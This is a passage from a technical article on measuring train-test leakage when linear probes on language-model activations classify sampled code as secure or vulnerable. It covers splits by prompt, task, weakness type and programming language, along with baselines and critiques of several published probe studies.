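No one seems to have published this test for probes on sampled code. Yan and Yao's dataset would allow it. For example, a researcher could train a probe on same-prompt pairs from four CWEs and test it on the fifth. This would remove the editing problem, because neither answer in a pair is a repair of the other. Length could still confound the results, for instance if secure answers tend to be longer because they contain extra checks.

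Yan and Yao also collected vulnerable programs by adding instructions such as "skip input validation" to the prompt, though they did not train their probes on these programs. If a builder used such instructions to get vulnerable samples for every CWE, a probe could learn to detect the instruction. It would then do very well on a held-out weakness without having learned anything about the code. Vulnerable and safe samples should therefore come from the same ordinary prompts.

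This means that testing some weaknesses takes many snippets. At the 5.9% rate for certificate validation, 400 snippets would include only about 24 vulnerable ones, which might come from just a few prompts. The builder can write more prompts for that weakness, or keep it in the training data and leave it out of the rotation.

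## Holding out programming languages

A probe that works on new weakness types may still work only in the languages it was trained on. For example, a probe trained on Python samples may have learned to recognize an f-string inside a database query, which doesn't help with C. Training the probe on one language and testing it on another can check for this, but sampled datasets often pose the same tasks in every language, so tasks leak from the training set into the test set.

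### Translated tasks are duplicates

Here is the first lookup function from the opening section, rewritten in JavaScript:

```javascript
async function getUser(db, name) {
  const rows = await db.query(`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '${name}'`);
  return rows[0];
}
```

The version in the second language does the same job and has the same flaw as the first. But even with names standardised and each string counted as one token, the two versions share only 2 of 44 distinct five-token shingles, a Jaccard similarity of 0.05. Hashing syntax trees doesn't help either, because parsers for the two languages build different trees. An embedding model trained on several languages may catch the match, but storing a task identifier with every prompt is more reliable.

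The activations may be much more alike than the tokens. Both prompts ask for a function that looks up a user, and a model that knows both languages probably represents the two requests similarly. The probe can then learn a task's usual label from its Python answers and apply it to the JavaScript ones, so the prompt leak can persist across languages.

Its size depends on how well a task's vulnerability rate in one language predicts its rate in the other. Suppose a rule scores each JavaScript snippet by *p*, the vulnerable share among the Python answers to the same task. If the JavaScript share averages one half and rises by β for each unit of *p*, then under the earlier assumptions

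AUC = ½ + β·E|p₁ − p₂|

With Python rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the AUC is 0.83 for β = 1, 0.70 for β = 0.6 and 0.50 for β = 0. If tasks that are risky in Python tend to be safe in JavaScript, β is negative and the AUC falls below chance.

### Shared tasks in CWEval

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) has 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in five languages. For each task, the model gets a function signature and a description that involves a risky operation but doesn't mention security. Peng and colleagues wrote a secure and an insecure solution to each task to confirm that the flaw can occur and that working code can avoid it. The security test runs the program on an attack input.

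The core set has 25 tasks in Python, 23 in JavaScript, 21 in C++, 20 in C and 19 in Go. Another 11 tasks cover memory errors in C. At most 19 tasks can exist in all five languages. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 CWEs have tasks in all five, so the real number may be close to 19. But two tasks with the same CWE are not necessarily translations of each other, so a builder would need to compare their descriptions.

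If every core task has a Python version, the 119 prompts cover only 36 separate tasks, 25 in Python and 11 on memory errors. For a probe trained on the Python tasks and tested on the Go ones, all 19 test tasks could then also appear in the training set.

Sternfeld and colleagues, who altered CWEval's prompts, give the five core counts as numbers of distinct CWEs, but these counts match the numbers of tasks. Their results also list two tasks for CWE-918, in which user input decides which server a program contacts. Treating each task as its own CWE would cause another leak, because holding out CWE-918-0 would leave CWE-918-1 in the training set.

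### Holding out the task and the language together

In the worked example, training on all 60 Python prompts and testing on all 60 JavaScript prompts leaves no new tasks in the test set. To avoid this, the builder can assign 48 tasks to training, eight per CWE, and keep the other 12 for testing. The builder then trains the probe on the Python prompts for the 48 training tasks and runs the main test on the JavaScript versions of the 12 held-out tasks.

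The other snippets provide useful comparisons. If the builder also sets aside 4 of the 20 Python answers to each training task, 768 snippets remain for training and the other 1,632 fill four test sets. The AUCs here are invented:

| | Python (in training) | JavaScript (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Task in training | 192 snippets, AUC 0.88 | 960 snippets, AUC 0.76 |
| New task | 240 snippets, AUC 0.72 | 240 snippets, AUC 0.64 |

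The 0.88 score comes from new answers to training prompts, so it reflects both the copy leak and the prompt leak. An ordinary split by prompt family gives 0.72, and a split by programming language alone would give 0.76. The score is 0.64 when both the task and the language are new.

On new tasks, the score is 0.08 lower in JavaScript (0.64) than in Python (0.72). Having seen the tasks in Python raises the JavaScript score by 0.12, to 0.76. Comparing only 0.76 with 0.72 would therefore wrongly suggest that changing the language does no harm.

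Part of that 0.08 drop may occur because JavaScript is harder to classify. To check, the builder can train a reference probe on the JavaScript versions of the 48 training tasks and test it on the same 12 JavaScript prompts. If it scores 0.66, only 0.02 of the drop comes from training on the wrong language.

Each language also needs its own AUC. Suppose the activations for JavaScript equal those for similar Python code plus a constant vector δ. Every JavaScript score then shifts by *w*·δ. The order of the JavaScript snippets doesn't change, so neither does their AUC, but the probe might label them all vulnerable at a cut-off chosen on Python.

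Twelve test prompts are too few for a precise result. With an intra-prompt correlation of 0.5, their 240 snippets contain as much information as about 23 independent ones. The builder can rotate the held-out tasks through five folds and then repeat the experiment with JavaScript as the training language. The builder should choose the layer using only data in the training language, because otherwise the test language is not fully held out.

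### Evidence from code correctness

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) used a joint split of this kind when predicting whether model-written programs pass their tests. They split 454 LiveCodeBench problems, each with versions in Python, C++ and Java, once for all three languages. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each wrote ten programs per problem in each language.

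The team then asked each model whether its program was correct and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of that request. On new problems in the training language, the probe's average AUC was 0.878 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.859 for gpt-oss. On new problems in another language, it fell to 0.790 and 0.693. The probability that the model gave to the answer "yes" can be used as a score without any training, and its AUC hardly changed, from 0.759 to 0.755 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.696 to 0.691 for gpt-oss. In a new language, the gpt-oss probe therefore performed about the same as this probability.

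Campos and colleagues also trained probes on activations from when the model wrote the program, which is closer to the usual design for sampled code:

| Model and token | Same language, pooled | Same language, within problem | New language, pooled | New language, within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, last token of code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.795 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-Coder, last token of prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.755 | 0.531 |
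| gpt-oss, last token of code | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.623 |
| gpt-oss, last token of prompt | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.669 | 0.478 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the pooled AUC is nearly the same before and after the model writes the code, so it mostly reflects which problems the model finds hard. Testing the probe on a new language lowered this pooled score but not the probe's modest ability to rank answers to the same problem. The gpt-oss probe ranked such answers much better in its training language, but lost more than half of its advantage over chance in a new one. A pooled score alone therefore doesn't show whether the signal that distinguishes one program from another carries over to a new language.

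The within-problem scores at the last prompt token should all be exactly 0.5, as explained earlier. The deviations may come from small numerical differences between runs, and they suggest that gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 in this column mean little.

#### Which comparison shows the drop

Campos and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's verdict on its own program was right. For this task they report each pair of languages separately. These are the AUCs for Qwen3-Coder:

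| Training language | Tested on Python | Tested on C++ | Tested on Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.670 | 0.628 | 0.636 |
| C++ | 0.636 | 0.874 | 0.701 |
| Java | 0.670 | 0.739 | 0.740 |

Comparing scores down the columns is a better way to measure the effect of a new language than comparing across the rows, because it keeps the test programs the same. Down the columns, the C++ probe is only 0.03 behind a probe trained on Python when both are tested on Python, while the Java probe is 0.135 behind one trained on C++ when both are tested on C++. Across the rows, the C++ probe seems to lose 0.24 when tested on Python, while the Java probe loses nothing on C++. Averaged over all six changes of language, both comparisons give a drop of 0.09, so the choice between them doesn't affect the average when every direction is run.

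#### Other predictors and a change of benchmark

Some methods carried over to new languages better than the full probe. One used a learned six-dimensional part of the activation. Copying this part from one program's run into another's usually transfers the verdict too. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on those six numbers predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUC of 0.758 in the training language and 0.728 in a new one. Random six-dimensional parts reached only 0.48 to 0.61 in a new language. But the method had no significant advantage for gpt-oss, or for predicting whether the program itself was correct.

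Two other methods helped less consistently. The first used the main direction of difference between passing and failing answers to the same problem. Its AUC for Qwen3-Coder was 0.807 in the training language and 0.799 in a new one, but for gpt-oss it fell from 0.760 to 0.666. The second, which needs no labels, measured how much a model's answers to a problem agree. It had no consistent advantage in predicting which problems the model would solve.

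Changing the benchmark while staying in Python could reduce a probe's performance more than changing the language. LiveCodeBench has algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use libraries. A Qwen3-Coder probe trained on one benchmark had an AUC of 0.48 or 0.52, about chance, when predicting verdicts on the other. Someone who trains on Python code from one dataset and tests on C from another therefore can't attribute the whole drop to the language.

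#### What carries over to security

These experiments concern correctness, and the results may differ for security. An algorithm that misses an edge case is wrong in any language, but a program's security often depends on a particular library's defaults. The signal for security might therefore carry over less well to a held-out language. It might carry over better for flaws that look similar across languages, such as pasting input into a shell command.

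No one seems to have published a joint split by task and language for a security probe. CWEval could support a small one, but at most 19 of its tasks exist in all five languages. Holding out a fifth of those tasks would leave about four for testing, so the result would have a wide margin of error even if the held-out set were rotated.

### When language and weakness change together

Holding out C usually also holds out most memory errors, because Python and JavaScript manage memory automatically. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study by Kharma and colleagues that found that memory-management flaws were most frequent in C and C++, and cryptographic and XML flaws in Java and Python. CWEval has the same imbalance. Its C memory tasks share no CWE with the core tasks, and it tests unsafe deserialisation and unsafe evaluation of input as code only in Python and JavaScript.

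If the languages differ in how often their programs are vulnerable, a pooled probe can also use the language as a shortcut. Suppose half of a dataset is C, with 60% of snippets vulnerable, and half is Python, with 30%. A rule that scores every C snippet above every Python snippet has an AUC of 0.65. Computing the AUC separately for each language removes this advantage.

Even the same CWE can involve quite different code in different languages. Santos de Moura and colleagues sampled 100 programs per CWEval task from each of 32 models and calculated the share of working programs that failed the security test. For improper checking of cryptographic signatures, the share was 0.73 in Go, 0.71 in C and 0.04 in Python. The insecure programs they inspected accepted any of several signing algorithms, whereas the Python library requires the programmer to name one.

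For unsafe deserialisation, the share was 0.80 in Python and 0.00 in JavaScript. Most of the Python programs reused an unsafe YAML loader that the prompt imported, while the JavaScript loader was safe by default. For log injection, in which an attacker forges log entries, the share was near the maximum in every language. So β in the earlier formula is likely to vary a lot between weaknesses. In the worked example, the 200 JavaScript snippets for deserialisation might contain almost no vulnerable code, which would make their AUC undefined. But many of these rates come from only one or two tasks, so a builder should measure them on their own prompts.

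#### Labels that differ by language

Static analysis also differs between languages. GitHub's *CodeQL full CWE coverage* lists separate queries for each language, even for the same CWE. For improper input validation, the JavaScript queries include checks for faulty HTML filters and double escaping. CodeQL may therefore miss more flaws in one language than in another.

Misses can be common. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test on code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and people found it in 74%. If a fraction *f* of the snippets labelled secure are really vulnerable, and the probe scores them like other vulnerable snippets, then

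measured AUC = (1 − *f*) × true AUC + *f* × 0.5

A true AUC of 0.80 becomes 0.71 when *f* is 0.3. If the analyser missed nothing in Python, the probe's AUC would appear to drop by 0.09 in the other language even though the probe did no worse. Security tests like CWEval's reduce this problem. Without such tests, the builder can have people check a sample of the secure labels in each language.

#### Separating the causes

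Wiryadi reports that scores in preliminary runs were at chance for the weakness types found mainly in C and C++, and leaves open whether the cause was the language, the weakness type or the number of samples.

Other results make it unlikely that C alone was the cause. Melo and colleagues' probes on C functions and Lbath and Amini's on C and C++ did modestly better than chance with much larger datasets. A signal that weak could easily look like chance in a small sample. But the studies used different models and data, so they are only indirect evidence that sample size was the cause.

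A builder can separate the three causes by changing one at a time:

| What changes | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Path traversal and command injection in Python | New tasks for the same weaknesses in C |
| Weakness type | Path traversal and command injection in C | Memory errors in C |
| Number of samples | The Python set, cut to the size of the C set | New Python tasks for the same weaknesses |

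The first two tests also need reference probes trained on the test language or weakness. If the third probe does no better than chance, the C set was probably too small to show whether the language or the weakness type mattered.

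## Checking a published probe result for leakage

Most papers score a probe under one split and describe that split in a sentence or two, but a reader with the dataset can still learn a lot about leakage. Some checks need only each snippet's text, prompt identifier, label and train–test assignment. Others require retraining the probe, which usually takes minutes once the activations are stored.

### Baselines without activations

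A prompt-identity baseline applies the earlier prompt rule to real labels, scoring each test snippet by the fraction of its prompt's training samples that are vulnerable. In the worked example, with a random split and prompts' vulnerability rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, this baseline would have an AUC of about 0.81. A probe that reached 0.83 on the same split would show little ability beyond recognising prompts.

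After a split by prompt, the test prompts have no training samples, so the baseline gives every test snippet the same score and its AUC is 0.5. Any other AUC means that some prompts are in both the training and test sets. For a split by prompt, the reader can instead score snippets by the share of samples in their CWE or language that are vulnerable, to see how well a probe could do by recognising the kind of task.

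A nearest-neighbour baseline finds the training snippet most textually similar to the test snippet and copies its label. Jaccard similarity on five-token shingles measures this well enough after standardising names. If the baseline does about as well as the probe, copying labels from similar programs could explain the probe's score, though the probe may work differently.

Comparing the nearest training snippet with a random training sibling as predictors of the test label helps separate leakage through near-copies from leakage through prompts. If a fraction *p* of a prompt's snippets are vulnerable and their labels are otherwise unrelated, two siblings agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which averages two-thirds when *p* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the nearest snippet's label is right 90% of the time and a random sibling's 67%, near-copies leak much more about the label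 than the prompt alone. If both are right about 67% of the time, removing near-duplicates will change little, because most of the leakage comes from prompts. Nearest-snippet accuracy well below 50% on balanced data suggests that the split has separated many minimal pairs.

A bag-of-tokens classifier is a logistic regression on how often each token occurs. It can score well without any leakage, because a token like `shell=True` may decide the label. But if it scores as well as the probe on new prompts, the probe's score is no evidence that the model represents security beyond the words in the code. For a probe that reads the last token of the prompt, the classifier should take only the prompt as input.

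### Checks that retrain the probe

To check for leakage, a researcher can shuffle the labels only among answers to the same prompt, retrain the probe and score it against the shuffled test labels. This keeps each prompt's share of vulnerable answers the same, so any pooled AUC above 0.5, apart from chance variation, comes from recognising prompts or kinds of task. Shuffling labels across the whole dataset does not reveal leakage, as explained earlier.

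The invented probe from the language example had an AUC of 0.88 on new answers to familiar prompts and 0.72 on new tasks. If shuffling within prompts lowered these to 0.80 and 0.68, most of the probe's advantage over chance would have nothing to do with which sibling is vulnerable, even on new tasks. The 0.08 drop on familiar prompts could come from losing copies or a real signal, since shuffling removes both. The within-prompt AUC should be close to 0.5 after shuffling, and a clear departure would suggest a programming error.

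Shuffling changes nothing for prompts whose answers all share one label. If most prompts are like this, the AUC will stay high after shuffling, whatever the model represents.

To check a dataset of pairs for leakage, a researcher can shuffle the labels of individual programs within each prompt and then form the pairs again. If no program or near-copy appears in both the training and test sets, the probe will be right about half the time. If some do, the probe can memorise their shuffled labels, and its accuracy will stay well above 50%.

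#### Accuracy against similarity

Another check sorts test snippets by their similarity to the nearest training snippet. A rising curve alone is weak evidence of leakage, because snippets with many near-copies tend to be conventional code, which may be easier to classify. The remedy is to score the same snippets with a second probe that has trained on none of their prompts. Here are invented results for 480 test snippets from the worked example:

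| Similarity to nearest training snippet | Snippets | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, prompt held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 240 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 96 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 72 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Below 0.5 | 72 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| All | 480 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

Holding out the prompt lowers accuracy by 0.20 overall, and about two-thirds of that loss comes from the 240 snippets with the closest copies. The second probe's accuracy also rises slightly with similarity, so easier code explains a small part of the curve. If the gap between the two columns were the same in every row, prompt recognition would be a better explanation than copying.

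#### Successively stricter splits

The most informative check, if the dataset allows it, is to score one kind of probe under several splits. These AUCs are again invented:

| Snippets kept on one side | AUC | What a large drop at this step suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 0.88 | |
| Near-duplicates | 0.84 | The probe relied on copies |
| All answers to a prompt | 0.75 | It relied on recognising prompts |
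| All prompts in a family | 0.72 | It relied on paraphrases or translations |
| All snippets for a CWE | 0.63 | It learned signs specific to each weakness |

The drop at the final step is a failure to generalise unless the paper claims that its probe detects insecure code in general, in which case it counts as a leak. Cross-validation makes the steps comparable because every snippet is tested once under each split. The training sets should be about the same size, and the layer should be chosen by grouped selection within each training set.

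If the AUC hardly changes, leakage is probably small. But copies with opposite labels may have hidden it, so the nearest-neighbour baseline is also worth checking.

### What activations add to other predictors

A probe and its baselines are easiest to compare when they use the same folds. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) is a good example of this, although it covers factual errors and not code security. It measures how much activations improve the detection of wrong answers when a classifier already has the other available information.

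In one task, two language models had to give the identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer was wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task consisted of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The baseline used the identifier or option chosen, surface features such as length, the answer's text, the prompt, and signs of confidence such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers.

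A logistic regression turned each kind of information into one score, and a second logistic regression combined the five scores. The full model received the same five scores plus one from the activations, so the difference in AUC between the two models estimates how much the activations add. The team kept all six answers to each identifier prompt in the same fold and computed confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts.

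| Model and task | Activations alone | Baseline | Baseline plus activations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.9438 | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.9148 | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8292 | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7916 | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically significant, but activations alone scored highest on the task where adding them helped least. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers in each answer had an AUC of 0.9826, compared with 0.9438 for activations. The equivalent baseline for sampled code might use only the names of the library functions that a program calls.

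A weak baseline can make the gain look large. When Li and colleagues removed the signs of confidence from Qwen's multiple-choice task, the baseline fell to 0.5684 and the gain rose to 0.257, even though the full model got worse. Llama's gain on that task shrank from 0.0596 to 0.0387 when the baseline was also given the explanations Llama wrote with its answers. They also checked that the combined baseline was not much worse than any of its five parts, because a badly combined baseline would exaggerate how much the activations add.

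Their data also show that a split by prompt can leave many exact copies of test inputs in training. In one variation, for each identifier, the team wrote a sentence stating that it exists and recorded activations for that sentence. The 10,168 records contained only 870 distinct sentences, and 93.4 to 93.8% of test records had an identical sentence in training. The AUC for activations alone rose to 0.9780, perhaps partly because of the repeated sentences. The team warns that the data do not support an estimate for unseen identifiers. In sampled code, a helper function that recurs across prompts would cause the same problem.

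They also planned a split that kept linked identifiers together, but would report no score for it if the largest linked group held more than 20% of the records or if there were fewer than 25 groups. Someone splitting code by near-duplicate groups could set a similar rule in advance.

### Same-prompt pairs in CODESEC-PAIRS

Yan and Yao report validation accuracies of 71 to 87% for their probes, measured on the same 20% of pairs they used to choose the best version of each probe. They do not state whether they kept all pairs from a prompt on the same side of the split, or how similar two programs had to be to count as duplicates.

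Counting the prompts could show that some programs appear in several pairs, but couldn't rule it out. If five of a prompt's ten answers are secure and five are vulnerable, they can form up to 25 pairs, but only 5 if each program appears in one pair. The dataset has 1,723 same-prompt pairs for cross-site scripting, which would require at least 345 prompts without reuse. If the released data contain fewer prompts for that weakness, some programs must be in several pairs, and the earlier pair-reuse calculation would apply to a random split of the pairs. Shuffling the program labels and rebuilding the pairs would then measure how much the probes memorised.

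The paper's results give a weak clue about memorisation. A probe on a whole layer has 4,096 inputs, while a probe on one attention head has only 128 and can memorise much less. For path traversal, the best layer probe reached at least 71%, while no head probe reached 65%. Memorisation could cause this gap, but so could a signal spread over many heads.

The other clue comes from steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model writes. Yan and Yao compared two steering vectors: the layer probe's weights, and the difference between the average secure and average vulnerable activations. The difference vector gave a better balance of security and correctness for all five weaknesses. We would expect this if the probe's weights partly fitted individual programs, though a probe can also classify well along directions that do little to control the output.

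Leakage between pairs cannot inflate the steering results, because Yan and Yao tested steering on 274 questions from a separate benchmark, SecCodePLT. Their best method, which steers towards both security and correctness, reduced the share of flagged answers from 54.9% to 3.9% for cross-site scripting and from 64.7% to zero for unsafe deserialisation, but only from 32.9% to 30.0% for path traversal.

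They chose the steering settings on the same questions, which favours the method. When they instead chose settings on 100 held-out pairs per weakness, their combined measure of security and correctness still improved for four of the five weaknesses. The steering vectors therefore carry over to new questions, but this does not show how accurate the probes would be on new prompts.

### Altered versions of one prompt

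Sternfeld and colleagues held out a random 20% of each request's altered versions, keeping the same proportion of each label. They do not mention grouping the versions by token position. If they did not, then for a typical test prompt, about 14 of the other 17 alterations to the same token would be in the training set.

The natural baseline scores a test prompt by how often those training alterations led to a good program. This baseline could do well for some tasks, because at least 70% of alterations at certain positions changed the outcome, although for most positions only a few did. The paper reports no such baseline, so we can't tell how much of the mean AUCs of 0.753 and 0.674 comes from recognising which word was altered.

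Choosing the best settings probably added little to the reported score. The team selected the layer and probe type by cross-validation within the other 80% of the data, and each model's five best settings scored within about 0.01 of each other.

The labels behind these AUCs also combine security with functionality. A program counts as good only if it passes both its functional test and its security test, so a harmless program that doesn't work gets the same label as a vulnerable one. Probes that predicted only whether the program works had similar mean AUCs, 0.731 for input-handling flaws and 0.675 for unsafe local choices. The main probes may therefore partly detect alterations that break the program. Comparing only programs that pass the functional test would isolate security.

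If a researcher held out token positions instead, as suggested earlier, all mentions of a repeated word should go on the same side of the split. In one Python task, altering either mention of "user ID" often changed the outcome, so a probe trained on one mention would have an advantage on the other. Neighbouring tokens should also stay together, since one word can span several tokens. Holding out whole tasks would be closer to the usual monitoring problem of predicting whether the model will answer an unfamiliar request securely.

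### Small random subsets of SVEN

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* trains and tests its probes on human-written functions from SVEN, so the groups to check for leakage are repair pairs, commits and repositories. For each of nine weaknesses, the team drew small random training and test sets. The paper does not mention keeping each vulnerable function in the same set as its repaired version. Separating them would tend to lower the score, while splitting similar functions repaired in the same commit across the two sets would tend to raise it, so the direction of any error is unclear.

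Average accuracy was 69%, 79% and 82% for the three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, but the test sets seem very small. Every accuracy for a single weakness is a multiple of 0.1, and every F1 score is consistent with a test set of five vulnerable and five secure functions. If each set had ten functions, an accuracy of 0.9 would have a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.98. The 82% average would be based on 90 functions, with a margin of error of about 8 points even if all of them were unrelated.

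The layer selected is the one with the smallest loss, but the paper does not specify on which data. With ten test functions, the choice could matter a great deal. If probes at 28 layers guessed independently, the best would typically get about 8 out of 10 right. However, the appendix gives accuracies for the last layer only, and their averages match the main results, so layer selection may have added little to the reported accuracy.

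The main text and the appendix are also inconsistent about which probe had averages of 69, 79 and 82%. The main text lists these figures for full activations, while the appendix lists them for compressed activations.

Leakage could also come from the model's input, where four labelled examples from the same dataset, two vulnerable and two secure, preceded each function. Adding these examples raised the 7B model's accuracy from 68% to 79%. The paper does not specify whether the examples could include test functions or their repaired versions. If they could, a test function's label might sometimes appear in the input before the function itself.

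SVEN is large enough for a stronger test that keeps each repository's functions in one fold. Wiryadi split SVEN's Python functions by project, and the probes still reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.85. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain all of the accuracy here, although Wiryadi mostly used other models.

### What a paper should report

A reader can judge most of these problems if the paper gives:

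- the number of prompts, prompt families and samples per prompt, the temperature, and the number of distinct programs after each normalisation step;
- the groups that stayed on one side of the split, and the number of test groups and test snippets with each label;
- for paired data, the number of pairs in which each program appears;
- the data used to choose the layer, the penalty and the training checkpoint;
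- AUCs under a random split, a split by prompt family and any stricter split that the claims require, plus the within-prompt AUC;
- prompt-identity, nearest-neighbour and bag-of-tokens baselines on the same folds;
- confidence intervals from resampling whole groups;
- a public file with every snippet's text, prompt, label and side of the split.
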